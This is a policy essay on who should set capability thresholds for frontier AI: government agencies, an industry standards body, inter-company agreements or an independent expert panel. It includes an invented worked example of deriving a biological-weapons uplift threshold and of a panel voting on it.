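*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal published in Washington, would have the government set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each model had the right safeguards. The proposal names no author, so readers can't check its author's interests.

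The plan follows the example of nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. But a nuclear site's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure, and biosafety levels mostly apply to known organisms. An AI model can become more capable when someone gives it better tools, so the agencies would have to specify how to test a model as well as the capability level.

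Government has the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because voters can remove the people responsible. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged the Senate in September to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. But agencies have secondary interests too. According to the hazard-scale proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. An agency that wants a model for its own hacking operations might favour strict limits on releasing such models and loose limits on building them.

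Governments can also keep their standards secret. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not published the document. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, officials had outlined it to a handful of technology companies, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it.

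Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ on who sets the standard:

- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would have the government set safety standards and put its own evaluators inside companies. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.
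- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and independent organisations would do the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. In its July version, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) explains, companies would write their own catastrophic-risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements and a yearly audit.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. By METR's latest estimate, the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models could be completing tasks 32 times as long after 18 months, and about three times as long after the six months allowed for the hazard scale.

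AI companies are also trying to shape the law. In June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules, in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026). Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The government would have had to prove danger, often with evidence that the company held, whereas a drug company has to show regulators that its product is safe before selling it.

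### An industry standards body

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was planning a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the planned authority would follow the model of FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027.

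FINRA works largely because of federal oversight. The law requires most brokers to belong to it, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules, and its board must have more public members than industry ones. Without similar backing, an AI company that disliked a threshold could leave the authority or never join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta has its own reasons to resist rules written by three competitors, but its absence would still leave a gap in the system.

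### Limits agreed between companies

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or what would count as passing the check.

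OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models, but a better score doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has gained.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive took a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic would take alone. After training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is also delaying part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

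Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days far too short. Häggström supposed that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. The waits would then total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. Anthropic would also decide for itself which models advance the frontier. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the plan to cost much.

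An agreement among companies would let each slow down without losing ground to the others, which a company can't do alone. But it would need someone to detect cheating, and it might break competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. In October, OpenAI accepted in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing AI development would need government intervention as well as collective action.

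### An independent panel

Another option is a panel of experts with no stake in AI companies, similar to the one the US National Institutes of Health convened on gestational diabetes. A legislature or agency would appoint the members and give their decision legal force. All four options are open to capture, in which the regulated companies gain control over the regulator's decisions, but by different routes:

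| Who sets the threshold | Expertise | Speed | Legitimacy | Openness to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Strong on weapons and security, weaker on the newest models | Six to 18 months to start, under current proposals | High, because elected officials oversee them | Moderate: agencies buy from the companies and compete with them for staff |
| Industry standards body | Strong on models | Could start by early 2027 | Low without government oversight | High: the companies create it and can leave |
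| Agreement between companies | Strong on models | Fast once rivals agree, but they may never agree | Low, because the public has no part in it | Complete: the companies set their own limits |
| Independent panel | Strong on harms, but relies on company witnesses about models | Probably months per decision | Moderate, or high if elected officials set the acceptable risk | Moderate: through appointments, job offers and control of evidence |

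Companies do best on speed and knowledge of their models, and worst on the two columns that concern conflicts of interest. An independent panel could learn much of what the companies know by questioning their staff. A company-run body would find it harder to gain legitimacy, because the companies would still be in control even if it added a few outsiders to its board.

### Starting from a risk the public accepts

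In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that limits on risk are sounder in principle than limits on capability, but that risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They would therefore set a risk limit first, use it to help derive capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds in practice. They consider regulators ultimately the most appropriate people to set the risk limit.

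An invented example shows how the derivation could work. Suppose that building a biological weapon takes five equally difficult stages, and that a novice using ordinary internet searches has a 10% chance of completing each one. If the stages are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Let n be the number of serious attempts a year, and T the extra yearly risk of a successful attack that the public will accept from a model. If the model raises the chance of completing each stage to q, it reaches the limit when:

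n(q^5 − 0.1^5) = T

With two attempts a year and a limit of one in 1,000, q is about 22%. A model would cross the capability threshold if it raised the share of stages that novices complete from 10% to 22%. Testers could measure this with harmless laboratory tasks.

Nobody knows how many people would try to build such a weapon, but the threshold depends only weakly on that number. If there were 20 attempts a year instead of two, it would fall only to 14%. The risk is much more sensitive to q, and a model that raised q to 30% would add nearly five times the permitted risk. Real stages also differ in difficulty, and someone who can complete one may be more likely to complete the next.

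Elected officials can choose T without knowing any biology, while n and the 10% are factual questions for experts. At present an AI company settles all three at once when it decides that a model's help is "significant", and outsiders can't tell whether it expects few attacks or accepts more risk.

### Carrying over the medical rules

The rules that medical societies have developed for guideline panels could mostly apply to a panel on AI:

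| Medical rule | Use for capability thresholds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Members declare their ties, and staff check them against a public database | Members declare shares, past jobs, job offers, consulting and free use of models | No public database records what AI companies pay people |
| The chair and most members have no relevant ties | The same, with company employees excluded | Few people who know frontier models are free of ties |
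| Members with ties may discuss but not vote | The same, with company staff as witnesses | The best-informed people can't vote |
| Members sell affected shares and take on no new ties | The same, with no talks about jobs at AI companies until after publication | AI companies can offer far more money than a panel |
| Funders have no part in writing the guideline | Public money or a compulsory levy pays for the panel | Companies still control access to their models |
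| People without conflicts summarise the evidence | A separate team with security clearance does so | Much of the evidence is secret |
| Trials test whether a new cutoff helps patients | Trials test how much a model helps novices | Nobody can run a trial with real attacks as the outcome |
| The panel answers set questions before changing a definition | It estimates how many models a change would affect, and its benefits and harms | Some answers would be guesses |
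| A recommendation needs a large majority | Raising a threshold needs a large majority | A threshold that proves too low is hard to correct |
| Patients or lay people sit on the panel | Members of the public and users of AI sit on it | They depend on others to explain the evidence |
| The panel reviews new evidence at least twice a year | It has a fixed revision date and can meet earlier | Models may change before it meets |

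The voting rule needs the most adjustment. Drug companies gain when a lower cutoff widens the definition of a disease, and requiring a large majority for any change makes that harder. AI companies gain from higher thresholds, so the same rule would also make it harder to lower a threshold that was already too high. A panel on AI should therefore require a large majority to raise a threshold but only a simple majority to lower one.

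The shortage of experts matters more for some thresholds than for others. For biological weapons, most of the relevant knowledge concerns pathogens, laboratory work and terrorism, and many experts in these subjects have never worked for an AI company. For automated AI research, the people who best understand the work mostly do it at AI companies, so a panel on that threshold would have to rely much more on witnesses with ties to those companies.

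Secrecy may be harder to overcome. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that people outside the leading AI companies have no dependable means of checking what those companies claim about safety and security. A team with clearance and legal powers could demand the evidence, but the public would have to trust the team. Outside critics of a threshold for biological weapons could read only part of the evidence, because the rest might help an attacker.

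Without outcome trials, a panel has to use substitutes, such as novices' success at harmless tasks. Substitutes can mislead, as they did with rosiglitazone, which delayed diabetes but carried heart risks. Similarly, a model could help volunteers with every laboratory exercise but be of little use to a terrorist who can't obtain the materials. It could also give volunteers little help with the exercises but still be useful to a terrorist.

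How well a threshold holds up as models change quickly depends partly on how the panel words it. If the panel defines the threshold by what novices can achieve with a model's help, it needn't rewrite the definition for each new model. The tests and the estimates of how many people might attempt an attack will go out of date sooner, but the panel can revise these separately.

### A panel on biological weapons

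Suppose Congress has adopted the limit in the example above, an extra risk of one in 1,000 a year, and has asked a panel to set the capability threshold for help to novices. The panel and its figures are invented.

It has 13 members: four microbiologists, two public health doctors, two specialists in evaluating AI, a terrorism analyst, a statistician, a biologist who uses AI every day and two members of the public. One of the doctors, who has no ties, chairs it. Scientists from AI companies answer questions at a recorded hearing but are not members.

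Ties from the previous four years count as conflicts. One of the evaluation specialists left an AI company 18 months ago, and the other works for an organisation that gets free use of companies' models. One of the microbiologists advises a firm that sells misuse filters, and so would gain from a lower threshold. All three join the discussion and leave before the vote. That leaves ten voters, none of whom evaluates AI models for a living, so the panel depends heavily on its written evidence.

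A separate team with security clearance and no ties prepares that evidence. It runs a trial in which science graduates attempt harmless tasks that resemble the five stages, some with a recent model and some with only internet searches. Those without the model complete 10% of stages. The terrorism analyst's best estimate is two serious attempts a year, but it could be as many as 20. The team gives the panel three options:

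| Threshold (share of stages completed with the model) | Extra yearly risk with two attempts | Extra yearly risk with 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 22% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 30% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

The panel rejects 30%, which breaks Congress's limit in both cases. A 14% threshold meets the limit in both, but a trial that could reliably distinguish 14% from 10% would need about 1,000 people in each group, compared with about 140 to distinguish 22% from 10%.

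The panel adopts 22% with a safety margin, by seven votes to three. A model counts as over the threshold until a trial gives a 95% confidence interval entirely below 22%. If 140 people each attempt one stage with the model's help, the model counts as under the threshold only if no more than 22 of them (16%) succeed. With 1,000 people, up to 19.5% can succeed. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards now has a reason to pay for a larger trial, whereas under its own policy it might have had no reason to run one.

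The three dissenters publish their argument alongside the decision. They prefer 14% because even a model at 16% would exceed the limit if there were 20 attempts a year. The panel's report also gives the vote count, the recusals and the reasons for rejecting each option. Laboratory details go into a secret annex. An official independent of the companies decides what belongs in the annex, and the panel states which of its conclusions depend on that material.

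The panel will reconsider the threshold in six months, or sooner if there is an attack, an attempted attack or a much better trial. It can lower the threshold by a simple majority, but needs eight of the ten votes to raise it. If each member were equally likely to vote either way, a proposal to raise it would pass about 5% of the time, compared with 38% under a simple majority. If the panel misses its revision date, the existing threshold stays in force, so a company can't escape the threshold by delaying the evidence.
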